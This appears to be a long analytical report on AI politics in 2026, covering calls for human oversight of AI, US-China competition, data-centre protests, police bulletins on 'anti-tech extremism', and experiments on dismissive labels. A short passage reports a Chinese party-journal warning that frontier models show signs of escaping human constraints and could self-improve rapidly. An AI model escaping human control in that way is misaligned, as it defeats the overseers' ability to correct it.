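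On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office set out plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain had removed the word "safety" from its institute's name less than two years earlier, but the prime minister still raised the subject. His speech set an agenda more than it adopted policy, and he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

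### Competition with China

Competition with China is a simpler explanation of American policy than any label. If the two countries are racing to build a technology that brings military and economic power, the one that slows down alone may lose. An official who believes this will resist a pause even if he respects the people asking for one. The Truthdig opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American primacy as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous.

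The record partly supports the explanation that the government feared losing the AI race. The government had declared "dominance" its policy three weeks before Vance spoke in Paris, Sacks cited China when he attacked the 90-day review, and Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". This fear explains the shorter review at least as well as contempt for doomers does, because 60 days is a real delay in such a fast-moving field.

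The race with China explains other decisions less well. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A government that put the race first would probably not sell its rival better chips, though supporters argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. The race also doesn't explain the effort to override state laws that require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, since those duties take little time. Commercial interests and a general dislike of regulation fit both decisions better.

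Trump also said that America was "leading by a lot". If so, it could delay briefly for testing and still be ahead, although a lead can shrink quickly. Altman said that companies could begin to pace themselves and would need the government's help with international coordination.

The idea that only China benefits from the warnings looks weaker than it did in September, though it is uncertain whether China would cooperate. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative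 Chinese outlet.

One essay does not bind the Chinese government, which could also benefit from encouraging its rival to slow down. American negotiators could learn more by proposing a limit that both countries can verify and seeing whether China accepts it.

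## Data-centre protesters, self-described Luddites and the term "anti-tech extremism"

While the White House argued with AI companies about safety rules, residents in many parts of the United States were fighting data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. These need a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, American data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy estimates that the share could reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Nearby residents bear most of the noise and the strain on water and power, even when the benefits are national.

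The opponents have no common programme. The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that studies terrorism, found that much of the online commentary against AI was about wealth going to a few dozen people. Other frequent themes were indifferent local officials, the environment, electricity rates and the automation of jobs. These concerns are closer to those of the AI ethics camp than the AI safety camp, though many residents belong to neither and just don't want to live next to a noisy data centre.

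Data-centre opponents also do not all belong to one party. In *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, Collins (2026) put the Republican share of the opposition's leadership at 55%. A 2025 review by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, reported the same percentage among elected officials who had opposed projects in their districts. The review counted politicians, so it does not show how ordinary opponents vote.

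Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed data-centre projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, though most of that sum was for delayed projects, some of which companies may have built later. In February 2026, New York State Senator Liz Krueger and Assembly member Anna Kelles introduced a bill to stop permits for new data centres for at least three years. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium two months earlier.

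Supporters of construction have a good argument against local vetoes. If a data centre benefits millions of people but burdens one town, the town may refuse a project that is worth building, and if every town does the same, none will be built. The usual remedy is to compensate the town through taxes, lower bills or a promise that the company will pay for its own power supply. This argument is about who should pay, as are many of the residents' complaints. "Anti-tech" is a poor description of someone who objects to a site or a bill, just as "anti-car" would be a poor description of someone who opposes a motorway through her village. The label fits better when protesters demand a stop to construction everywhere because of what AI does.

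### People who call themselves Luddites

Some critics of the technology industry now call themselves Luddites, the name ITIF gave out as a mock prize. The journalist Brian Merchant did much to rehabilitate the name in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history that compares the mill owners of 1812 with companies such as Amazon and Uber. Merchant argues that the Luddites understood machines well and fought employers who used them to cut wages and degrade work. An 1812 letter from Yorkshire, signed "Ned Ludd", supports this view. The writer says the Luddites will never lay down their arms until the House of Commons passes an Act "to put down all Machinery hurtful to Commonality". This wording implies that some machines are not hurtful and that people should judge each one by its effect on the community. Like Hobsbawm's account, Merchant's fits the framework knitters better than the croppers.

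Teenagers in Brooklyn founded the Luddite Club, whose members swapped their smartphones for flip phones and met in Prospect Park to read and draw. Students elsewhere started clubs of their own. Their complaint is about attention and habit rather than wages, so they share little with the knitters except a willingness to refuse a device. Other critics have adopted the slogan "Summer of Ludd", an echo of 1967's Summer of Love.

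David Friedberg, the investor and podcast host, uses "Luddite" to attack people who fear that AI will take their jobs. The serious argument behind the insult is that two centuries of new machines have not produced lasting mass unemployment. But a self-described Luddite can accept that history and still point out that the croppers among the original Luddites lost their trade. Neither fact shows whether AI will replace workers faster than new jobs appear.

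People can benefit from adopting a label meant to insult them. In 1906 the *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" to belittle militant campaigners for women's votes, who adopted the word and made it the title of a newspaper. In experiments by Adam Galinsky and colleagues (*The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*, 2013), observers saw people who applied a hostile label to themselves as more powerful, and came to see the label as less negative. The labels were mostly slurs against social groups, so the result may not carry over to a word for an opinion.

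Unlike Russell and Tegmark's defence in 2015, Merchant's disputes what the word means, so it covers a warehouse worker as well as a professor.

Reclaiming the name has drawbacks, however. The first Luddites burned a mill and murdered a man, so anyone who takes their name has to keep explaining what they admire about them. A resident who only wants a quieter cooling system may resent activists calling her campaign Luddite. And a group can change how its supporters hear the word without affecting how the police classify the group.

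### The police documents

In May 2026 *WIRED* reported that unpublished intelligence documents about opposition to AI had circulated among the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres. Fusion centres are offices where federal, state and local police share information with one another, emergency workers and some private companies. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, counts 80 of them. States and localities run them with federal money and staff. Congress and the department set them up to fight terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, but they soon took on crimes and hazards of every kind.

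Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* traces the phrase that drew most attention to New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, part of the city's police, although headlines often attributed it to federal agencies. The bureau warned that "anti-tech violent extremist activity" and "large-scale protests" might follow if AI kept improving quickly for another five years. Computing's reporters thought the phrase seemed to be a new classification. Although the bureau specified "violent" extremist activity, the same forecast included large-scale protests, which are legal.

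The documents group together very different conduct. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* reports that the New York bureau highlighted the case of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group that held extreme views about AI and that investigators have linked to several murders. Several fusion centres, meanwhile, were following town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained.

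A separate bulletin came from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The Intercept published it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026). The centre wrote that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres, and it listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects speech, assembly and petition, so the indicator covers largely legal conduct.

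| Conduct in the documents | Where it appears | Is it legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Killings linked to LaSota's alleged group | New York bureau | No |
| Writing online about a wish to "burn down" data centres | Philadelphia bulletin | Often, unless it is a genuine threat or likely to set off immediate violence |
| A reference to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*, and a Facebook meme | Philadelphia bulletin | Yes |
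| "Disruptive First Amendment activity" | Philadelphia bulletin | Mostly, though blocking a road or shouting down a meeting may not be |
| Taking photographs, watching security arrangements, attending demonstrations | Documents that *WIRED* obtained | Yes in public places |
| Complaining at town halls and budget meetings | Several fusion centres | Yes |

The Philadelphia analysts acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centres near the city. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could*, the bulletin appears to date from 4 December 2025, names no author and devotes about three of its 13 pages to data centres. The analysts relied on online news, a journal article and reports that Homeland Security had compiled from public information. They had "medium confidence" in the threat, which in intelligence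 work normally means that the information is plausible but poorly corroborated.

Some posts were more worrying than memes. Users of a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites had discussed ways to disrupt data centres, and someone had written about visiting them with explosives. An officer who read that would be right to look into who wrote it and whether the writer had any explosives. But the analysts had much less basis for concluding that extremists "will likely escalate" their targeting, because they knew of no earlier local attack.

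### The case for watching

There had been real attacks elsewhere. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note that read "No Data Centers". Days later, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors charged a Texas man who, according to the indictment, carried a document advocating violence against AI executives and investors. The Counter Extremism Project, which describes both cases, adds that the courts must still decide the allegations and that two incidents do not amount to a movement.

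Mauro Lubrano, who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, describes what he sees as a wider trend of sabotage and terrorist attacks in Europe and North America in *War Against Technology* (2026), including an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025. In the Netherlands, police arrested hundreds of people after a protest against a Microsoft data centre turned violent, and seized break-in tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*.

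Anger at AI can also be hard for counterterrorism officers to recognise because they usually look for known organisations, flows of money or loyalty to an ideology, and an angry neighbour or a dismissed worker may have none of these. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article in the *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, that AI is changing labour markets and institutions in ways that make political violence more likely, whether or not the attackers use AI themselves. A person whom an AI system has harmed may not know which developer, customer or agency to blame, but can find a nearby data centre or the local councillor who approved it. As companies protect their own buildings better, attackers may turn to substations and cooling systems, where one person could cause a lot of damage.

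His framework is theoretical and does not predict how often attacks will happen. The best available evidence on frequency comes from The Soufan Center, which found hundreds of posts with threatening language but concluded that they were a small fraction of the discussion. Many organisations sceptical of AI or worried about it also distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's home and from violence in general.

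All of this justifies investigating threats, but not using protest as an indicator of violence, because nearly everyone flagged would be harmless. Suppose that 100,000 people oppose data centres and ten of them are planning an attack. If an indicator such as "disruptive" protest applied to nine of those ten and only 5% of everyone else, it would flag about 5,000 harmless people, and fewer than one flagged person in 500 would be planning an attack. These numbers are invented, but the result is similar whenever attackers are rare and the indicator is common.

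The Counter Extremism Project recommends looking instead for a specific target, reconnaissance, the means to attack and movement towards action. These are much better signs, though a journalist or campaigner might also take photographs and note where the guards stand, which can count as reconnaissance. An officer has to see several of these signs in the same person before they mean much.

### The civil-liberties reply

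Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the bulletin was an effort "to demonize community opposition" to data centres. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told *WIRED*, in comments repeated by Computing, that officers file suspicious activity reports under loose standards and often about vague or innocent behaviour. When such reports arrive in large numbers, he argued, officers can see in them whatever they already expected to see.

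The police department's spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, replied that its assessments were "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". The centre may well not have intended to do so, and agencies do need to warn one another about threats. But officers elsewhere had to rely on the bulletin's wording, with no chance to ask what "disruptive" meant.

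The record of fusion centres supports the critics. Sledge and Biddle recall that the centres previously issued warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups including opponents of fracking. The Brennan Center says the federal government has not ensured that fusion centres use their resources properly.

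The most serious precedent is in Atlanta, where activists tried to stop the construction of a police training centre they called Cop City. According to the climate news site Drilled, Homeland Security monitored their posts and passed its findings to Atlanta police and state investigators for months. Federal analysts concluded that damage to property in this cause was consistent with "anarchist violent extremist" and "environmental violent extremist" ideologies. From December 2022, authorities charged more than 40 forest defenders, protesters and organisers with domestic terrorism, which carries up to 35 years in prison in Georgia. The federal reports may not have led to the charges, since property had been damaged and the state could have used its terrorism law without them. But the case shows that members of a movement that analysts have linked to violent extremism can later face terrorism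 charges.

Heavy policing might also make violence more likely. Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating lawful opposition as a security threat may convince people that peaceful protest is pointless. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, published by Tech Policy Press, concludes that police should look narrowly for violent intent while politicians respond to the complaints. That is sensible, but it depends on politicians being willing to act. Some complaints also can't be resolved to everyone's satisfaction, because a town must either accept or reject a data centre.

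The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the same news, *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), classes the story as an "AI hazard" because the development and use of AI could plausibly lead to unrest. The New York police considered the same possibility but named the risk after the people who might protest.

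### The claim that China is behind it

Industry groups and officials also accused opponents of data centres of serving a foreign power. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), pro-AI groups said they had tracked a barrage of social media messages they believed came from bots run by China, its proxies and its allies. Critics of data centres replied that the industry was using China as a "bogeyman".

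There is some evidence of Chinese involvement. On 10 June 2026, OpenAI reported a cluster of ChatGPT accounts from China that had written English posts about data centres raising Americans' electricity costs. The company called the campaign the "Data Center Bandwagon", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). OpenAI builds data centres and gains if people distrust their opponents, but its finding is believable because it can see which accounts use its product. The campaign's name also suggests that opposition to data centres already existed. The report of these posts doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind, and what they said about electricity prices could be correct even if they were Chinese propaganda.

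That month, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee requested a briefing from the FBI and the White House. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate what he called a network of foreign actors led by the Chinese Communist Party. His main example was a group of left-wing non-profits funded by an American businessman in Shanghai. He complained that the department had charged nobody in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), but conceded that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources (Cotton, 2026).

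On 14 September, in a series of posts calling fears of AI a hoax, President Trump told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) collects the posts. In another, Trump called people who say that AI will destroy the world, or that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood, "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". He also wrote that the "outburst" was happening only because the United States was so far ahead of other countries. China would gain if America stopped building, but that doesn't mean China organised the opposition.

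Two days later the Justice Department published a notice about unregistered foreign agents. The law firm Wiley Rein quotes it in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). The notice acknowledges the First Amendment and reminds the public of two laws:

- **FARA** requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or individual to register and disclose it. The maximum sentence for a wilful violation is five years in prison.
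- **Section 951** makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors generally use it for conduct that resembles spying, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

Klippenstein describes the notice as part of a war on opponents of AI. He points to its timing and its warning about people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", which includes public demonstrations. But he concedes it identifies no protests. In *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement interprets the same notice as an attack on people who oppose the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. These differing interpretations suggest that the department wrote the warning broadly, and they give reason to doubt that data centres were its particular target.

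The laws are narrower than the alarm suggested. Under FARA, someone is a foreign agent only if they act at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. A resident who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill does not have to register, even if Chinese accounts post the same opinion. But "request" could cover a good deal of ordinary contact with people abroad. In *Foreign Agents Registration Act*, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law calls the act overly broad and vague, and says that officials have repeatedly "weaponized" it against non-profits and activists.

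A week after the notice, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, wanted the Internal Revenue Service to examine tax-exempt groups that the two men linked to China. A non-profit that loses its exemption may also lose its donors, so even a request for an examination can frighten a small organisation.

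### From an insult to a police file

Calling people "Luddites" or "doomers" can make others less willing to listen to them, but everyone can see who used the word and respond. The Philadelphia bulletin was confidential for almost six months. During that time, other police agencies could read it, but the people whose posts it cited had no way to object.

"Anti-tech violent extremism" is a police category, not a crime. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a general offence, so prosecutors charge acts such as arson. Such categories matter earlier, when officers decide whom to watch and what to record. The FBI may open a preliminary inquiry, called an assessment, without evidence that anyone has committed a crime, though not solely because of protected speech. The bureau told *WIRED* that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

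| Consequence | State of the evidence in autumn 2026 | What the label has to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Police collect posts critical of data centres and share them | Documented in Philadelphia | Little. The bulletin used the older category "domestic violent extremists" |
| Fusion centres follow public meetings | Reported from the documents *WIRED* obtained | Possibly a good deal, but police also attend heated meetings to keep order |
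| Police arrest residents at meetings | Documented in several states | No arrest is known to have resulted from a bulletin |
| Prosecutors charge a man over the attack on Altman's home | Documented | Nothing. Throwing a petrol bomb is a crime whatever the motive |
| The tax service examines non-profits | Members of Congress have asked for it | The accusation concerns China, not hostility to technology |
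| Prosecutors charge a data-centre protester as a foreign agent | Feared, with no reported case | The same accusation about China |
| Prosecutors bring terrorism charges against non-violent protesters | Feared, with Atlanta as a precedent | It could matter a great deal |
| People stop speaking or attending | Feared, and nobody seems to have measured it | It could matter even if no one is ever charged |

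People sometimes censor themselves when they think the government is watching. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence, even though reading the articles remained legal.

Opposition to data centres has not visibly collapsed in the same way. In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) described it as growing across the country in September 2026, more than three months after the documents became public, and reported that local officials were receiving threats. Some residents may still have stayed at home, particularly immigrants, who risk deportation as well as arrest, but their absence would be hard to notice while the opposition as a whole was growing.

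## Experiments on whether a label lowers belief

No published experiment seems to have tested whether "Luddite", "doomer" or "alarmist" makes people doubt a warning about technology. Almost thirty years ago, Winner claimed in MIT Technology Review that the Luddite label keeps sceptics out of policy debates, but this still has not been tested experimentally. The closest label that psychologists have studied in any depth is "conspiracy theory". Like "doomer", it suggests that a fear is irrational and that the evidence for it can be ignored, though it describes a claim rather than a person.

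### Two experiments with no drop in belief

The sociologists Ginna Husting and Martin Orr argued in 2007 that calling an explanation a conspiracy theory discredits it, however good the evidence is. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), Wood tested this on Americans recruited online and paid about a dollar each.

In Wood's first experiment, 150 people rated how likely 20 statements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen were general suspicions, for example that the government secretly commits terrorism on its own soil. The other five described things that American officials really did, such as mind-control experiments on citizens without their consent. Wood called the statements "conspiracy theories" for 67 people and "ideas" for 83. The suspicions scored 2.46 on average in both groups. The real events scored slightly higher when called conspiracy theories (3.34) than when called ideas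 (3.23), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The participants in the first experiment may already have made up their minds about such claims, so for his second experiment Wood invented a scandal that none of his 802 participants could have heard of. They read a news story in which Canada's governing party denied spending public money on its re-election campaign. The headline began "Conspiracy Theories Emerge" for 404 of them and "Corruption Allegations Emerge" for the other 398. The first group rated the accusations at 4.81 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and the second group rated them at 4.89. This difference could also easily be due to chance.

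The label appeared only in the headline, and 156 of the 802 people read carelessly enough to confuse the two politicians in the story. When Wood left those people out, the gap grew slightly, to 4.74 against 4.86, but it could still have been due to chance. The label also worked no better on people who were sceptical of conspiracies in general.

### What these experiments could have missed

An experiment that finds no effect may have been too small to find one. Researchers measure this with statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. They usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups of n people each, and the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the smallest difference they can detect with 80% power is about

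2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

The answer is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings spread around the average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% limit, and 0.84, from the 80% power.

The smallest detectable difference is 0.20 standard deviations with 802 people (n = 401) and 0.46 with 150 people (n = 75). Wood's groups were not quite equal, and he used a slightly stricter limit in the second experiment because he had planned to check the data halfway. Neither changes these figures noticeably.

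Suppose exactly half the public accepts a claim, and opinions follow a bell curve. A drop of 0.20 standard deviations would reduce support from 50% to 42%, and a drop of 0.46, which Wood's first experiment could have missed, would reduce it to 32%. His second experiment was much more sensitive, but it would probably have missed a label that reduced support for a proposal by five points, which is enough to decide a close vote.

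In Wood's second experiment, the data were compatible with anything from a rise in belief of 0.07 points to a fall of 0.23 points (about 0.2 standard deviations) on the seven-point scale. Wood's results are good evidence against a large, immediate effect but weak evidence against a small one.

### Disbelief first, label second

Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, began by repeating Wood's first experiment with 170 Americans, 85 in each group. They asked seven questions about each statement, including whether other people would ridicule anyone who believed it. In the only one of 14 comparisons that reached significance, people thought the real events somewhat less likely when those events were called conspiracy theories. One significant result among 14 is weak evidence, and people's agreement with the same statements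 did not fall.

Afterwards, Douglas and her colleagues asked participants which term they had seen. In the "ideas" group, 42 of the 85 wrongly remembered "conspiracy theories". Many people evidently supply the label themselves, so both groups may have responded to the same label. The one significant difference disappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had misremembered, but this left only 43 people in the "ideas" group, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 0.5 standard deviations.

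The other three studies tested the opposite causal direction, whether disbelief leads people to use the label. In Study 2, 199 students at a British university rated how far they agreed with various statements and how far they would call each one a conspiracy theory. Those who agreed less used the label more, but the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.22, so belief accounted for just 3 to 5% of the variation. The formula above doesn't apply because there were no groups to compare. The study had 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.20, not 0.14 as Douglas and colleagues state. A correlation of 0.14 is the smallest that would count as significant.

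A correlation cannot show whether the label or the disbelief came first, so Studies 3 and 4 varied how believable the statements were. In Study 3, 150 people each rated ten pairs of statements, with one plausible and one implausible version in each pair. One pair claimed that the US government caused the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the 2004 Asian tsunami. In Study 4, 74 people rated four plausible statements and 77 others rated four implausible ones. On a scale where 5 meant most like a conspiracy theory, the implausible statements scored 4.13 and the plausible ones 3.40. The difference was almost 0.9 standard deviations, about twice the smallest effect a study of that size could reliably detect.

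It is less certain that disbelief caused the difference. In one of the four pairs, the plausible statement was that drug companies conduct risky research that can harm the public, and the implausible one was that they deliberately spread diseases. Only the second describes a plot, so people could have called it a conspiracy theory simply because it fits the definition. That pair produced by far the largest gap. In another pair, both statements described a plot to influence the public, one through hidden messages on television and the other through radio waves and aircraft trails, and the gap was small and not significant. Disbelief probably makes people more likely to use the label, but by less than the headline result suggests.

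If "doomer" works in the same way, an investor who already thinks AI extinction is a fantasy calls Amodei a doomer for that reason, and followers who agree repeat it. The word would then be most common where concern about AI was lowest, even if it had never changed anyone's mind. Persuading people to stop using it would achieve little, but evidence that made them take the risk more seriously would also make the word rarer. Researchers could check this by comparing the same people's posts before and after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If disbelief drives the label, people whom the attack worried should have used "doomer" less afterwards.

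A sceptic may choose a label because of what he already thinks, and the label may then sway a listener who has no opinion yet. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a label is most likely to sway listeners when the speaker is a trusted member of their own group, or when they hear it for years. They also point out that "fake news", another term sceptics favour, does seem to immediately affect whether people judge something true.

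### "Just another conspiracy theory"

Husting and Orr answered Wood in a paper with the philosopher M R. X. Dentith. Dentith, Husting and Orr (2023), in *Does the Phrase "Conspiracy Theory" Matter?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults about the assassination of President Kennedy. Each person saw one of three statements and moved a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true):

- The assassination involved people other than, or in addition to, Lee Harvey Oswald.
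- The "conspiracy theory" is justified, and other people were involved.
- The unjustified belief that other people were involved is "just another conspiracy theory".

Belief that others were involved averaged 6.25 with the first statement, 6.22 with the second and 4.79 with the third. The share of people with strong belief was 47.8% with the first and 29.6% with the third. That is a fall of 18 percentage points, or 38%, though Dentith and colleagues call it about 60%. They conclude that the label can affect belief when someone uses it dismissively.

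However, apart from the label, the third statement also differs from the first in calling the belief "unjustified", which might lower the ratings by itself. A more serious problem is that agreeing with the first statement means believing in a conspiracy, while agreeing with the third means rejecting it, so the researchers had to reverse the scores for the third. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. If that tendency added 0.73 points to every answer, it would raise measured belief by 0.73 in the first group and lower it by 0.73 in the third. This would produce the 1.46-point gap the survey found, even if the label had no effect. The actual tendency may be weaker, but the survey cannot separate its effect from the label's.

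The table compares the five tests of whether the label lowers belief, using the actual group sizes. Differences are in standard deviations.

| Test | People in each group | Smallest drop it could reliably detect | Drop found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, real events called "ideas" or "conspiracy theories" | 83 and 67 | 0.46 | None (a rise of 0.10) |
| Wood, invented scandal | 398 and 404 | 0.20 | 0.07, compatible with chance |
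| Douglas and colleagues, agreement with the real events | 85 and 85 | 0.43 | None (a rise of 0.04) |
| Dentith and colleagues, label in a sentence defending the theory | 335 and 327 | 0.22 | 0.01, compatible with chance |
| Dentith and colleagues, "unjustified" and "just another" | 335 and 338 | 0.22 | 0.49, but the question was also reversed |

### Labels for people

An older set of experiments is closer to the case of "doomer" and "Luddite" because it tested names for a policy's supporters. Nelson, Gwiasda and Lyons (2011), in *Vilification and Values*, studied disputes in which two popular values conflict. According to Badger, in *Tarring Opponents as Extremists Really Can Work*, students read about a campaign against Augusta National, a golf club that did not admit women. Some versions called the campaigners "people" and "citizens", and others called them "radical feminists" and "extremists".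 A third kind described the world such radicals supposedly wanted, including shared locker rooms. The policy was always the same, but students who read the extremist language supported it less.

Nelson's explanation is that most people value both equality and a private club's right to make its own rules, and find it hard to choose between them. Hearing that one side is extreme lets them choose the other without rejecting equality. AI policy involves a similar conflict, since most people want both safety and new medicines. The label "doomer" could let an undecided person support faster development while still considering herself in favour of safety.

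This is the best experimental evidence that anti-progress labels might work, though it has limits. The participants were undergraduates, 233 of them in one experiment, according to Ohio State University's *Want to defeat a proposed public policy*. "Militant" and "extremist" are stronger words than "doomer", although a plain name such as "environmentalist" was sometimes enough to have an effect. Badger reports that only some students changed their position, and Nelson thought others may see such language as a sign that the speaker has run out of arguments.

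Researchers could easily test this directly by showing everyone the same warning about AI, attributing it to "an AI researcher" for half of them and "an AI doomer" for the other half, and then asking separately about the warning and the person who gave it. They would need about 3,100 people to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, because the required sample quadruples when the effect size halves.

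### How people receive warnings about AI

Warnings of extinction may fail to persuade the public even when nobody attaches a label to the speaker. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last, although existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

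This result was inconvenient for the researchers, who work in advocacy and campaigning and want policies against catastrophic risk. To explain it, they suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They admit they have not tested these explanations for AI.

Forced choices of this kind measure preference, not belief. Some message has to come last even if all 18 alarm people, and the test had no control group that read no message, so the results do not show whether a warning of extinction raises, lowers or has no effect on concern. Hoes and Gilardi, who had a control group, found that headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. The two findings are compatible, because a warning of extinction can raise concern and still be weaker than a message about jobs. Individual wording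 also affected the forced-choice results. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, accounted for most of the mental-health theme's poor score.

The framing test offers another explanation for why concern about extinction has not attracted a mass movement. If messages about extinction appeal to people less than messages about jobs when neither includes an insult, the lack of a movement is not evidence that the label "doomer" reduced support.

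A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 seems to point the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard then raised counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded.

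The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but people chose from seven wide ranges, so this was a shift of only one range.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
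| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One further person had heard nothing at all. The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.

Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if rises and falls were equally likely. The shift was therefore almost certainly not random, but that does not establish what caused it. The study had no control group that answered twice without hearing the talk, or after hearing a talk by a sceptic. Some people may have given a higher number out of politeness, although the poll was anonymous. Soares also gave the talk and co-authored the study.

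The audience was also self-selected. About 180 people came to hear Soares, whose book title predicts that everyone will die, and half of them answered both surveys. Many critics would call him a doomer, yet his listeners moved towards his view, which suggests that someone with that reputation can persuade people who are willing to listen. But anyone put off by the word "doomer" would have stayed away, so the surveys could not detect that effect, which is the one that matters most here.

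### Funders, editors and legislators

All these studies test people who have already read or heard the message. A funder, editor or legislator first decides what to read and whom to meet, and a label could affect that decision. If a legislator's assistant declines a meeting because the visitor is "one of the doomers", the legislator never hears an argument that might have been convincing.

People in these jobs also have to defend their choices to a board, readers or voters. An editor may believe a warning and still reject the article because colleagues would laugh at it. The participants in Wood's experiments were anonymous and faced no consequences for their answers.

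Small effects can matter more where only a few succeed. Suppose a foundation funds the top 10% of proposals, and proposal scores follow a bell curve. If a label lowered a typical proposal's score by 0.2 standard deviations, about the smallest effect Wood's larger experiment could detect, the proposal's chance of funding would fall from 10% to about 7%. Nearly a third of the labeled proposals that would otherwise have been funded would be rejected.

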